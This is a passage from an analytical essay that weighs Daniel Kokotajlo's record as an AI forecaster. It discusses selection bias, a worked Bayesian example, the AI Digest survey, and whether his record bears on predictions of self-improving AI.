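Kokotajlo also argued from other people's records. He said that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked," whereas people who expected AGI too soon, such as Amodei, were a small minority. He cited the success of Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who in the 2000s was already predicting AGI in the late 2020s. But that forecast has not come true yet, and Kokotajlo was choosing his examples from memory. The AI Digest survey is a more systematic test, and people with short timelines had no advantage in it. The survey is still limited, because it covered one year and even the people with longer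 timelines mostly expected human-level AI by 2040.

Sceptics can also object that Kokotajlo is famous because his essay succeeded, and that with enough forecasters somebody was bound to succeed. *2025 in AI predictions* shows how easily this could happen again. It includes Julian Schrittwieser's forecast that AI would work alone for full days by mid-2026, which looks fairly accurate, and Vector Taelin's forecast that AGI would probably arrive in 2026, a year with less than a month left. In a few years people will be more likely to remember Schrittwieser's forecast.

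As a hypothetical example, suppose an exceptional forecaster has a 40% chance of writing an essay as accurate as Kokotajlo's, and an ordinary one has a 5% chance. If 20 ordinary forecasters try, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, so the existence of one accurate essay proves little. How likely its author is to be exceptional depends on how rare exceptional forecasters are. The essay's accuracy raises that probability from 10% to 47% if one forecaster in ten is exceptional, but only from 1% to 7% if one in a hundred is.

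But few people wrote comparable essays in 2021, and the AI Digest survey largely avoids the problem of singling out a forecaster because he did well, since Kokotajlo entered it before anyone knew the answers. His result there was good but not astonishing, which suggests that he is skilled at short-term forecasting, but that many other people are too.

A harder objection to answer is that predicting chatbots and agents is a different task from predicting AI that improves itself. Erdil could accept every success in the 2021 essay and still doubt the software-only singularity, because the published essay contains no prediction about it. Kokotajlo can reply that the first part of the process is no longer speculation, since METR has found evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. But the strength of that evidence does not depend on his essay. His record on this question is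 also poor so far, since the August model with his inputs had given the November speed-up less than a 4% chance. He underestimated the speed-up, so the miss is no reason to think he exaggerates, but it shows that his success with chatbots did not carry over to measuring how much AI was helping researchers.
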